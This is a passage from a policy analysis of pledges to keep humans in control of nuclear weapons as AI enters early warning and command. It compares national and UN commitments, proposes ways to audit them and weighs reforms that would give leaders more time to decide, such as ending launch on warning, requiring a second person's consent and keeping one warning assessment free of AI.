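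The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of the pledges. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

### What the words cover

In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France went further. In a joint paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The treaty recognises these three states, Russia and China as nuclear powers.

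The most important word in this pledge is "informing". Satellites, warning officers and briefers all help to inform a president, so the pledge applies from the first minute of Blair's timeline. The word "executing" means it also covers the crews who turn the keys.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower statement in November 2024. They affirmed the need for human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is only the middle step. Either government could let an AI assess the attack, write the briefing and rank the options without breaking that commitment. The narrow wording may have been necessary to get a joint statement with China.

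American wording has also changed slightly. In its nuclear policy review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. In its May 2026 report to the next NPT review conference, the Trump administration promised one "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one. But the earlier version required a person in every critical step. Without the words "all actions critical to", a single officer somewhere between the satellites and the president might be enough to keep the promise.

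The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" applies to weapons that need a person to select and authorise their targets. Warning software does not engage targets, so an officer could not learn from this definition what being in the loop for "informing" involves.

Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It says that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This protects the steps that follow the president's decision. The section is a statement of policy and gives nobody the job of enforcing it. Congress passes a new defence act every year, but the Association's list includes no later provision on the subject.

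The other states' pledges are mostly short. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent unauthorised actions. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use. It said "some states" had made this commitment, although the wording used by the United States, Britain and France does not include "meaningful".

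Of these pledges, only Russia's mentions judgement. Russia told the 2026 review conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, according to an unofficial translation. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, adds that Russia called this approach an "immutable constant".

### One false alarm tested against each pledge

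Suppose an AI program reads satellite data and wrongly reports a large missile attack with 97% confidence. Three minutes later, the leader authorises a launch, and crews carry it out. In Blair's timeline, the radars could not yet have detected anything, and the human warning teams would only just be giving their first assessment.

| Pledge | What it protects | Has the state broken it? |
|---|---|---|
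| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Every critical step in informing and executing the decision | Yes, if nobody assessed the warning; arguable if an officer only passed it on |
| US report, 2026 | A human role in informing and executing | Yes, if no person handled the warning; otherwise probably not |
| Section 1638 | Human action in carrying out the decision | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision itself | No |
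| Britain alone, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | No |
| China, 2025 | Human responsibility, and control of weapons | No, because the launch was authorised |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement | Arguable |
| India, 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | No |
| Pakistan | Meaningful control over decisions on use | Arguable |

Most of the pledges survive a mistaken nuclear war intact, because a person made the decision and other people carried it out.

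Whether the state kept its promise under the 2022 joint formula depends on what happened during the three minutes. If the alert went straight from the program to the leader's screen, the state broke its promise, because no person took part in an action that was clearly critical to informing the decision. If a warning officer read the label aloud over the telephone, a person was involved, but it is hard to see what the officer controlled. A government lawyer could reply that the officer was free to object, but experiments on trust in machine advice give reason to doubt that this freedom would make much difference.

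According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), "in the loop" has historically meant that a person would "verify and analyze" what the warning systems reported, as well as make the launch decision. Reading the label aloud would not meet that standard, because nobody verified anything.

The United States can't have meant its 2022 promise literally, or it was breaking that promise on the day it made it. Even the earliest missile-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and nobody looks at each signal that such filters discard. That filtering would be critical to informing a president if it removed a real missile track. The United States presumably meant something looser, such as a person reviewing the result before it reaches the leader, but it hasn't published a definition.

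Every pledge in the table would rule out a computer that launched weapons by itself. That is useful, but few governments seem to want one. It is more likely that a person will act on a computer error, which most of the pledges do not rule out.

### The votes at the United Nations

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on a resolution about AI in nuclear command. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations.

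The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than most of the national pledges. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications system. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to promise that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It is debatable whether the false alarm above would count as initiating a decision, because the program did not choose to launch, but nobody would have considered launching without its alert. A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind states.

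The eight states that voted against the text in committee included the United States, Britain, France and Russia, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained.

Three of those governments had already promised much of what the resolution asked for. Its preamble quotes the 2022 formula, but credits only France and Britain for it and mentions the United States only for the narrower statement with China. A "no" vote is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to automate its launches. Some of these governments may have objected to the opening line, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, or to the request to publish policies and inform international forums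 about them.

The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which its delegation said risked "creating a global governance regime", although it had supported a similar text in 2024. The full Assembly passed the resolution by 167 to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against. The majority was much larger than for the nuclear resolution, which suggests that many governments will support talks about military AI but become more cautious when the subject is nuclear command.

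The companion resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Kimball called such exchanges inconclusive. The 2026 NPT review conference also ended without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. The American and Russian reports to it are therefore separate national statements rather than a common commitment.

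The 2025 resolution put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that in November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting a Mexican-led initiative to keep decisions on weapons of mass destruction under human control. No vote on a new AI text had been widely reported by 4 December 2026, so the 2025 votes remain the best guide to governments' positions.

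On that day, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The parties have no nuclear weapons, so the appeal required nothing of them and put only political pressure on the states that do.

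Voluntary guidelines have not filled the gap. Kimball notes that the first draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI included the broad "informing and executing" formula, but the published version left it out. A 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that included the formula, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. The summits have continued, most recently in A Coruña in 2026, but Kimball says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support.

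### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control of weapons with AI an important constraint and holds the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. It raised the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to requirements for "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

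The false alarm supports Russia's point. Lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether the officer who read out the AI's label had meaningful control, and a lawyer arguing in bad faith could use the term to defend almost any practice. If a treaty used the term without defining it, governments would probably accuse each other of violations that nobody could prove.

Yet Russia's own 2026 report relies on "involvement", "judgment" and a "decisive role", which are just as vague. A government may describe its own practice more loosely than it would write a legal duty, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But if vagueness were Russia's only objection, it could propose definitions. Rejecting a term as undefined without offering a definition also keeps a state free of obligations.

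A workable definition could avoid the word "meaningful" altogether. For example, states could agree that a person controls a warning only if three facts are true:

- The person saw evidence that did not come from the AI.
- The person had the authority to reject the AI's assessment, or to report it as doubtful.
- The person recorded an assessment and a reason before the warning went to the leader.

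Investigators could check each of these from logs and interviews. The officer in the example would fail the first and third. The definition is only an illustration, and its obvious weakness is that an officer could glance at a radar screen and write "agree". It would still be much harder to satisfy by accident than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

### Whether a loose pledge is worth having

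The Arms Control Association calls the existing commitments "meaningful first steps". A loose pledge is easier for rivals to accept, and a precise one might have kept Biden and Xi from agreeing on anything. Even a loose pledge can reduce the fear that a rival has automated its launches, and government officials can cite it when they object to a risky project.

Mennesson and Harjani make a similar case for the UN resolution, which they think provides a platform for dialogue despite the nuclear states' opposition. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more sceptical, because of rivalry between the powers, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a platform is useful only if the nuclear states use it. As of July 2026, the major nuclear states were not actively discussing how to enforce the principle.

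The main argument against loose pledges is that they offer false reassurance. A minister who can truthfully tell parliament that a human is in the loop may stop asking what that human does. The danger seems real, but it is a reason to make pledges more precise rather than abandon them. Kimball calls the principle "necessary" but "clearly insufficient", which seems about right.

### Rules that officials could apply

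Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The simplest safeguard would be a written risk assessment before a military adopts an AI tool for nuclear command. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no American process for judging proposals to adopt such tools. The assessment could cover how often the software misses attacks and raises false alarms, what the crew does when it fails, and whether a simpler change would save as much time. If software saves a minute by connecting advisers faster, a better telephone system might do the same with fewer new ways to fail.

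The Arms Control Association's 2024 brief warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations. It would then pass a test drawn from the same simulations, so the assessors should write their own test data. They should also include signals that could be mistaken for a nuclear attack, such as those from a conventional strike, which the brief warns an algorithm might misread as the start of a nuclear one.

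Other proposals would keep AI out of particular functions. The Arms Control Association has a project on "firebreaks", barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use without human approval. For example, Kimball, the group's director, says that algorithms that help with early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons, and that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a war. The group's 2024 brief proposed requiring a person to carry the warning system's output to the command system.

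A rule requiring a physical gap is a good one because an engineer can check compliance by looking for a cable. The gap would stop a software fault from turning a false warning directly into a launch order. But it would not have prevented the false alarm in the example, because a person carried the warning across the gap and a leader acted on it. For that failure, it matters more whether the person at the gap must add something, such as a second sensor's report, or only repeat the message.

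The limit on targeting would probably have greater drawbacks. Software that chooses targets could hide bad assumptions from the president, but software that flags old entries for a person to recheck might prevent an error like the one at the school in Minab. A sensible rule would ban software from choosing targets but allow it to flag old entries.

Any limits would have to apply to systems already in use. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analysing large streams of data. It is unclear from the statement whether any of those streams feed nuclear warnings, so a list of permitted and forbidden functions should start with an inventory of the systems already running.

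### Who would check, and how

In the United States, existing institutions could do much of the checking. In the 1980s, Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed NORAD's warning computers. Those reviews are a useful precedent because outsiders examined one of the most secret parts of the nuclear system and published some of their findings. The office that wants to buy the software should not be the only one to assess it, so Congress could have the GAO review the risk assessments too. It could also refuse to fund any tool that lacks one.

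Auditors could inspect the physical gap, read the logs and interview crews. They should also test whether people catch errors, because a log may record an approval that nobody thought about. If auditors planted false AI alerts in exercises over a year and crews rejected the first 29, the auditors could be about 95% confident that crews would accept fewer than one in ten such alerts under similar conditions. The exercises would also need correct alerts, as in crew training, and the result might not hold in a real crisis.

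Kimball also wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing international group of government experts. The reports would cover the states' AI tools, the measures they have taken against nuclear risks, and possible further limits. This duty would be stronger than the one in the UN resolution, which asks states only to inform forums voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

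Such a group could compare reports, notice gaps and ask questions, but it would depend on what governments chose to disclose. States would have some good reasons for secrecy. For example, a detailed list of false alarms might show an enemy how to cause one. As one compromise, governments could give cleared legislators the full record and give the international group a shorter report on which functions use AI, which are off limits, and how many people must assess a warning before it reaches the leader.

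Checking a rival's compliance would be much harder because, as Lin argued, a state could easily disguise what its code does. An inspector could more easily confirm that a cable is missing than verify a program, but only from inside the room, and no nuclear state is likely to let a rival's inspector in. Russia and China also have no publicly known counterpart to the GAO's reviews, so an agreement that relied on domestic auditors would make American compliance far more visible than theirs.

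That imbalance is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but it isn't a good reason for a state to delay its own audits. A government that finds and fixes a fault in its warning software is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do. Kimball rightly notes that national policies can change with the government, and so wants legislation and international agreements. In the same speech, Kimball also calls for an end to plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give a leader more time rather than regulate the software.

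## Procedures and force postures that lengthen decision time

In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide, mainly because the United States wants to be able to fire its silo missiles before an attack destroys them. Training can help a leader use those minutes well, but a government can also give its leader more time by changing its weapons or its launch rules. Some nuclear-armed states already give their leaders much longer.

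### How other states would order a launch

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, pieced together who can order nuclear use in eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, but found nothing authoritative on North Korea. Secrecy makes several entries uncertain. The last column is a rough judgement based on each state's weapons and public policy.

| State | Who can order nuclear use | Pressure to decide within minutes |
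|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | High in a large attack on the silos |
| Russia | Probably any two of the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff | High |
| China | Heads of two committees, but one person holds both posts | Historically low, probably rising |
| Britain | Prime minister alone | Low |
| France | President, plus a senior military aide who holds half of the codes | Low |
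| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Prime minister, as head of the National Command Authority | Unclear |
| Israel | Prime minister and defence minister, or another minister if one person holds both posts | Unknown |

Requiring more people to agree to a launch doesn't necessarily give them more time to decide. Russia probably requires two people to agree, yet the National Security Archive (2019) thinks Vladimir Putin's public statements in 2018 strongly suggest a plan to launch on warning. Britain leaves the decision to one person, who could take days to make it.

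Britain can wait before retaliating because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. In 1998 the government announced that this submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire. An attack on London would not damage it, so a prime minister would lose little by waiting to find out what had happened. The comparison with the United States has limits, because Britain has no silo missiles to lose and relies on an ally that has them.

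China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Its leaders planned to retaliate after an attack, however long that took. China has since built large fields of missile silos. According to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*, outside analysts say China's new early-warning and rapid-response systems could support launch on warning for those silos. This capability does not mean China has decided to launch on warning, but if it does, its leader will face the same short deadline as an American president, with a newer warning system and crews who have less experience of its faults.

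India and Pakistan have councils for nuclear decisions, but Wellerstein could not establish whether any member other than the prime minister can block an order, so these systems may be no more collective than the American one. A council could slow a decision to use nuclear weapons first. Under attack, its members might not have time to meet, because missiles between the two neighbours would arrive within minutes.

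The American deadline is also newer than American nuclear weapons, since the National Security Archive's documents show that a launch-under-attack option entered the US war plan only in the late 1970s. In the early 1960s, according to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara furiously told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived. Soviet planners also ruled out launch on warning at first, because their warning systems were too poor, and considered riding out an attack, which would have given leaders time to choose a response. Speed still mattered to both countries, because both also considered striking first.

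### Perimeter, a machine for waiting

The Soviet Union also gave its leaders more time to decide by building Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test in November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart.

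Leaders had to switch Dead Hand on. Its sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation, ground shocks and jumps in air pressure. If the sensors found such signs and the leadership was dead, officers could fire command missiles, which would pass the launch order to every nuclear missile still intact. *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, in the Citizen, says the officers had to authorise this step, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Blair wrote in 1993 that the warheads would launch "automatically". He may have meant the steps after the officers' decision, but the accounts differ on how much the machine did by itself.

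Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the command system, said that Perimeter existed partly to prevent a mistaken launch. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes his explanation from a 2009 magazine article. If radar picked up an ominous but unclear signal, leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait, instead of having to choose between launching on a doubtful warning and risking death before they could retaliate. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, they could turn the system off.

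The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter gives this account some support, because a secret system can reassure the leaders who know about it even though it can't frighten an enemy. Still, the explanation comes from an insider looking back, and no public record shows a Soviet leader using Perimeter to wait out an alarm. Perimeter could also give a false indication of attack itself, which RAND lists as one of three ways an accidental nuclear war might begin. An earthquake or a large conventional explosion might resemble part of what the sensors were designed to detect, and an officer in a sealed bunker would have few ways to check.

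### Ending reliance on launch on warning

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the most recent formal statement of American nuclear policy, keeps the ability to launch during an attack, before impact, but says the United States "does not rely" on it because its forces can withstand an initial attack. Ronald Reagan signed a similar directive in the early 1980s that also called for keeping Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do. Yet according to Blair, exercises in 2018 still pressed the president to decide within six minutes.

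Writing for the Arms Control Association, Blair proposed giving up both launch on warning and the silo missiles. Submarines, which can wait months for an order, would become the core of the force. Military aides would concentrate on getting the president or a successor safely to a command centre that could survive an attack, instead of getting a decision before the silos were hit. The deadline for a decision would move from about minute 17 to hours or days after the attack.

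A president could get most of that time more cheaply by keeping the silo missiles and ordering commanders to plan and rehearse on the assumption that they will not launch before an enemy warhead explodes. The order would cost almost nothing and a later president could cancel it, but a rival could not check that it existed.

The most obvious objection to waiting is that the United States could lose its land-based missiles. Blair counted as many as 400, each normally carrying one warhead, which is about a quarter of the 1,550 warheads the United States could deploy under New START, the arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026. He also counted about 200 warheads on the two submarines usually ready to fire in the Pacific, and the country has other submarines at sea. A prompt launch might also achieve less than it seems to. In 1979, the White House adviser William Odom pointed out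 that the American missiles in the launch-under-attack plan would hit "empty Soviet silos", and that their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving in a later strike.

Defenders of the option to launch quickly reply that it may prevent an attack in the first place. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested on ways to give the president more time, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended keeping the option, because an attacker has less reason to attack if it can't be sure of finding the missiles in their silos. They carried out the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, by interviewing 33 specialists and trying out their ideas in a workshop and two tabletop exercises.

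The study's own findings weaken that argument, though it is reasonable. Chambers and colleagues write that Russia, the only state that could consider such an attack, would almost certainly fail to destroy most American nuclear forces unless it became much better at tracking submarines. They also call a massive strike with a good chance of success "extremely unlikely". On this evidence, prompt launch adds a little deterrence against an attack that would already be close to suicidal, but it creates some risk of launching on a false alarm. The case for prompt launch would be stronger if AI or better sensors made submarines easy to find.

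Other proposals would physically delay a launch, for example by storing warheads separately from missiles. The Department of Defense objects that such "de-alerting" could make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides had removed their warheads, the first to reattach them would gain an advantage, and each might read the other's preparations as the start of an attack. This objection is strong, particularly for a state with few weapons at sea, but it is much weaker against a decision to wait, which leaves the warheads on the missiles.

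The Pentagon's current review could change some of this. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of defence policy, told senators in March that there would be no formal posture review. A less formal one is under way. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", or trying to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Such plans reward speed, so relying on them less might relieve some pressure on the president. The published reports don't cover what the review will do about launch on warning.

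### Ordering a response that waits for explosions

The risk of an attack on the leadership is the strongest argument against waiting. Submarines may survive for months, but they need an order, and a president who waits may be killed before giving one. Of the threats to decision time, Chambers and colleagues worry most about a cruise missile or a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon aimed at leaders in Washington. Better sensors would improve the president's chance of escaping, but even perfect ones would add only seconds or minutes.

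A delayed-response order would separate the decision to retaliate from its execution. For example, a president might say at minute 15: "If sensors confirm at least ten nuclear explosions on American territory, and you can't reach me or a successor within an hour, carry out this option." If nothing explodes, the order lapses. If the president survives, they can cancel it or choose another option.

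In Blair's timeline, this gives the president at least ten more minutes to find out whether the attack is real, and the evidence available by then is far better than any radar track. It doesn't give more time to choose targets, because the president still has to name a response before impact. Much of what this requires already exists. The United States has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. The National Security Archive notes that these commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack. Washington withdrew much of this authority at the end of the Cold War, out of concern for civilian control.

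Such an order also brings risks that an ordinary delay does not. A country other than the one on the target list might have caused the explosions. A rule that the officers must first identify the attacker would reduce this risk, but officers cut off in a damaged command centre might be unable to do so. An officer might also carry out the order after a surviving successor had agreed to a ceasefire that the officer hadn't heard about. A short expiry time would make this less likely. An enemy who learned the threshold could stay just below it. Humans should therefore keep control of the order, and it should apply only when nobody with authority can be reached.

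### Requiring a second person's consent

Several American proposals would require the president to get someone else's agreement before using nuclear weapons first. The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman want the defense secretary to confirm that the order comes from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists propose requiring agreement from the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice-president and the speaker of the House. If nobody could reach them in time, the president would decide alone. A 2017 bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go furthest, requiring Congress to declare war and specifically authorise a nuclear strike.

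A confirmation step would add anything from a few minutes for a telephone call to days or weeks for a vote. Its main benefit is a second judgement, which Russia, France and Israel already seem to require in some form. It would also help against faked orders. Blair worried about these in 2018, and AI-generated voices have since made them easier to produce.

As they stand, these rules would do little to prevent a launch on a false alarm, because most exempt retaliation. A president who launches on a false alarm is using nuclear weapons first but believes it is retaliation. Lawmakers could close this gap by defining first use as any launch before a confirmed nuclear explosion. The second person would then have to join the call within minutes, or the president would have to wait.

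Whether that person would improve the decision depends on how independently they think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president would wrongly approve a launch in 20% of convincing false alarms, and that a second official judging alone would do so equally often. If their errors were independent, both would approve in 4% of cases. If the official always followed the president, the figure would stay at 20%. Groups show deference in simulated crises, which suggests a result between the two.

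A veto would also block some justified orders. If two people each independently refused 10% of them, 19% would fail. That would be serious for a state about to lose all its weapons, but a country with submarines at sea could reconsider the next day. Wellerstein also raises the worry that an enemy might try to disable the system by killing the second official. Returning authority to the president alone in that case would reduce the incentive.

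It isn't clear how many people should have a say. Wellerstein suggests that small groups are more open to groupthink, while members of large groups may stop feeling responsible for the result. A colleague of his sums up some early sociology as "two people can get things done, but three or more gum up the works". Nobody has tested this hypothesis on nuclear decisions. Involving Congress would not necessarily restrain the president, since individual members have often been more warlike than the president.

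The American system depends partly on an informal veto. Two serving or former heads of Strategic Command said in 2017 that they would refuse an illegal order, but Blair noted that the Pentagon would normally send the order straight to the launch crews, so a general's attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. During Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him before acting on any strange orders from Richard Nixon. Wellerstein asks why anyone reassured by such checks would not want them written down. One objection is that a formal veto for generals would weaken civilian control, which is a good reason to give the veto to a civilian instead.

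### Separating urgent decisions from the rest

Most nuclear decisions a president is likely to face would not have to be made within minutes. Chambers and colleagues consider the most likely case to be a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, perhaps against American allies. The pressure to respond would then build over hours or days. An attack on the silos or the command system, which would leave only minutes to decide, is the least likely case. Decisions about striking an enemy's weapons before it can use them fall in between, and the time available for them may be impossible to judge.

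A simple rule could separate urgent nuclear decisions from those that can wait. A decision would count as urgent only if the head of Strategic Command could name the option that was about to disappear and say when. Without such a deadline, the president would have to consult the cabinet, hear at least one non-nuclear option and perhaps get a second official's consent. Daniel Post, the former nuclear strike adviser, told NTI that sole authority has little benefit when time is not critical. The rule would extend the decision time for a limited strike from minutes to hours and leave the procedure for a massive attack unchanged.

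Its main weakness is that almost any decision can look urgent to someone who wants to act. Chambers and colleagues cite a worsening battle and wavering allies as reasons to hurry after an enemy's first nuclear strike, and warn that the enemy may be counting on paralysis in Washington. Those dangers are real, but they grow gradually, and a leader can weigh them against the value of another hour's information. Requiring commanders to state exactly what would be lost, and by when, would make it harder for them to present a preference for acting quickly as a necessity.

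The current review makes this reform more relevant. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more limited nuclear options. These would create more situations in which a president could use nuclear weapons without facing an incoming attack. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in November to drop the plans for more limited options. Colby also said in August that officials were re-examining the guidance on nuclear use, including the defense secretary's authorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). That guidance would be a natural place for a consultation rule, though Colby did not mention one.

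### A dissenter and an assessment without AI

One small reform would be to include a standing dissenter on the emergency call, who would argue that the warning is false. This would take a little time but improve how the rest is used. Chambers and colleagues report that by 2019 the scripts for these calls had become more conversational and exercises focused less on a massive attack. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's account of a president under pressure to decide, unless the wording had changed but the deadline had not.

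To keep the job from becoming a formality, procedures could require the dissenter to answer one question: "If this attack were real, what should we be able to see by now that we don't?" The answer might be a second radar track, or submarines leaving port. The dissenter would need access to the sensor reports and should not work for the commander who briefs the options. A persuasive dissenter could talk a president out of believing in a real attack. As with a veto, survivable forces make that mistake less harmful, but it could still stop the president from reaching safety, so evacuation should begin before the dissenter speaks.

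The second reform would keep one assessment free of AI. A small team would receive sensor readings and telephone reports from the radar sites, without seeing any AI label, summary or probability. It would report to the president separately, and officers could not describe an attack as confirmed until it had reported. If the AI and the team agreed, the president would have somewhat better evidence than from either alone, and if they disagreed, the president would know that the warning was in doubt.

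This channel does not lengthen decision time and may shorten it. If software produced an assessment at minute one and the team needed until minute four, the three minutes between could be used to gather advisers and move the president, but not to confirm the attack. That is probably a good trade-off. Chambers and colleagues argue that because earlier warning gains so little, the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms and keep relying on several independent sources.

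Keeping the two channels independent would be difficult, because both might use the same satellite, and automatic filters process its data before anyone sees them. The team would also need regular practice to keep the skills that justify having it. The same approach could extend to the list of options, since Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that hurried commanders may receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out more creative solutions.

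### Direct lines between leaders

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A direct line might settle a question before leaders have to decide, though it doesn't extend their deadline. A simple denial is weak evidence, because leaders would deny launching an attack whether or not they had done so. In the Proud Prophet wargame, both sides explained themselves over a hotline, and neither believed the other.

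A message is more useful if the other side can check it. For example, a Russian officer might report that a research rocket will fall into the sea at a given place in six minutes. American radar crews could check the rocket's path against this prediction before the president had to decide. Such reports would work best over a line between the two countries' warning centres, because the radar crews need the information. In 1995, Norway's notice of its rocket launch reached Russia but not the crews who saw the rocket.

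Blair notes that during the Cold War, Moscow gave Washington advance notice of missile launches by mutual agreement. More countries now test missiles, and fewer of their tests are predictable. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the United States had long experience of crisis talks with Russia but had made little progress with China. Kimball says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either country on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

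An enemy could use a hotline to stall by claiming that an attack was an accident while launching more missiles. A president who already planned to wait for explosions before retaliating would lose little by listening. Because software can now imitate a leader's voice, a text line with authentication codes would be safer than a voice call. A hotline may be most valuable after a limited strike, when the two leaders have hours to agree to stop.

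### Disputes that depend on secret facts

Some of these arguments can't be settled in public. The case for waiting depends heavily on how many submarines would survive and whether orders would still reach them after an attack on Washington. Chambers and colleagues supported their public report with a classified annex. Blair once wrote a study for a congressional research office about weaknesses in the command system, and the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive has been unable to find it.

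The targets of a prompt launch are secret too, so outsiders can't tell whether Odom's complaint about empty silos still applies. They also don't know whether current American plans include a delayed-response order, or what condition Perimeter is in. Legislators with security clearances could ask about the American plans and publish a conclusion without the details.

Other disagreements would remain even if every classified file were released. No document can show how much a Russian leader's fear of a prompt launch reduces the chance of an attack, because that depends on a decision nobody has had to make. It is easier to test whether two people judge a warning better than one, and this requires no classified information. Researchers could give the same simulated alarms, some real and some false, to individuals and to pairs in which either person can refuse to act, then count how often each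 group accepts a false alarm or rejects a real one.
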